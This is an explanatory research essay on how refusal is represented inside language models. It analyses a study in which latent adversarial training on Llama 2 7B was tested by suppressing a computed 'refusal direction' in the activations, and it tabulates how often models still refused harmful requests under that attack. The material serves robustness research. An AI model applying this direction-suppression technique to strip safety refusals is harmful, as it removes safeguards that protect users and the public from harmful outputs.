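In language models, researchers have studied the internal representation of refusal. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, examined latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs a model's activations during training instead of its input:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

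Here $f$ is the early part of the model, $g$ is the rest, and $\theta$ contains the weights of both. The inner step finds the most damaging change to the activations, and the outer step trains the model to give the right output anyway.

Abbas and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 2 7B, a chat model from 2023: the original, one trained with LAT, and one with adversarial training on its embeddings, the numerical form in which the model receives words. To measure the refusal representation, they recorded activations for 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and took the difference within each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in these differences.

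LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal over more. The first two directions accounted for 74% of the variation with LAT, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% with embedding training. Most of the increase over the original model came from the second direction, whose share rose from about 5% to 20%.

Next, they intervened. For each model, they calculated a "refusal direction" from the average difference between harmful and harmless instructions. They then suppressed a refusal direction while the models responded to 520 harmful requests. The table shows how often each model still refused:

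| Model | Suppressing its own direction | Suppressing the original model's direction | Suppressing the LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT made the model more resistant to directions taken from other models but more vulnerable to its own. The second claim is based on a difference of 3.5 points (16.9% versus 20.4%). If the two results are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 8 points, so chance could explain the difference.

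The comparison also changes two things at once, the model and the direction. With the same direction, the LAT model refuses more often than the original, by 5.4 points using the original's direction and 6.2 points using its own. Switching from the original's direction to the LAT model's lowers refusals by about 9 points in either model. LAT therefore seems to have made the model slightly more resistant, but it also gave the attacker a more effective direction, which more than cancelled the gain.

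That direction worked best against all three models. If an attacker could try every direction in the table, the LAT model would have the highest refusal rate, at 16.9% compared with 13.7% and 10.8% for the other two, although its lead over embedding training is within the margin of error. Which model is safest therefore depends on whether the threat model includes attackers who can use a direction from another model.

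The suppression experiment shows that refusal depends on these directions. It doesn't show that concentrating refusal in two directions made the LAT model's direction more effective, because nobody varied the concentration separately. Abbas and colleagues also don't report how often the models refused before the intervention, so some of the differences may have existed before it.

### Evidence from newer models

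A search of preprints found no direct replication of the Llama 2 study on models from 2025 or 2026. Related work suggests the result may not carry over unchanged. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three other training methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The training method changed how the models computed refusal, but the architecture also affected how reliably the researchers could steer refusal. No method spread refusal over many components while also preserving general capability and keeping refusal easy to correct with small edits.

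*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) comes closer to a causal test. It traces the concentration of refusal in a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters to training examples that nearly all begin their refusals the same way. Fine-tuning on more varied openings could spread refusal over more directions and make it harder to suppress. This supports the idea that concentration makes refusal fragile, but changing the training data may also have changed the model in other ways.

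A single direction may not adequately describe refusal. *Minionese* also cites a 2025 study that found whole families of directions that can control it. If so, a model could still refuse when one direction is suppressed, because the others still work. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with models trained to have several refusal directions. When the researchers suppressed some of them, the rest could still make the model refuse.

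### Separating the representation from the training

To show that a changed representation produces the improved robustness, a researcher would have to change the representation and the rest of the training separately. One way is to restore the old representation in the trained model and copy the new one into the original model, then attack all four combinations. Suppose the models refuse these shares of attacked requests:

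| | Old representation | New representation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 85% |
| Trained model | 55% | 90% |

The new representation raises the refusal rate by 35 points in both models, while the rest of the training raises it by only 5. If the trained model still refused 90% of requests with the old representation, the new one would be a side effect of the training.

Such a swap could also damage the model, because its later layers learned to work with its own activations. The researcher would need to check performance on ordinary tasks and make random changes of the same size for comparison. Each combination also needs its own adaptive attack, since an attack tuned to the old representation could fail against the new one even if the model is no more robust.

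For the Llama 2 models, the researcher could spread the LAT model's refusal signal over more directions, leave the rest of the model unchanged and recalculate the most effective direction to suppress. If concentration made the model's own direction so effective, the refusal rate should rise above 16.9%. Concentrating refusal in the original model should push its rate below 20.4%.
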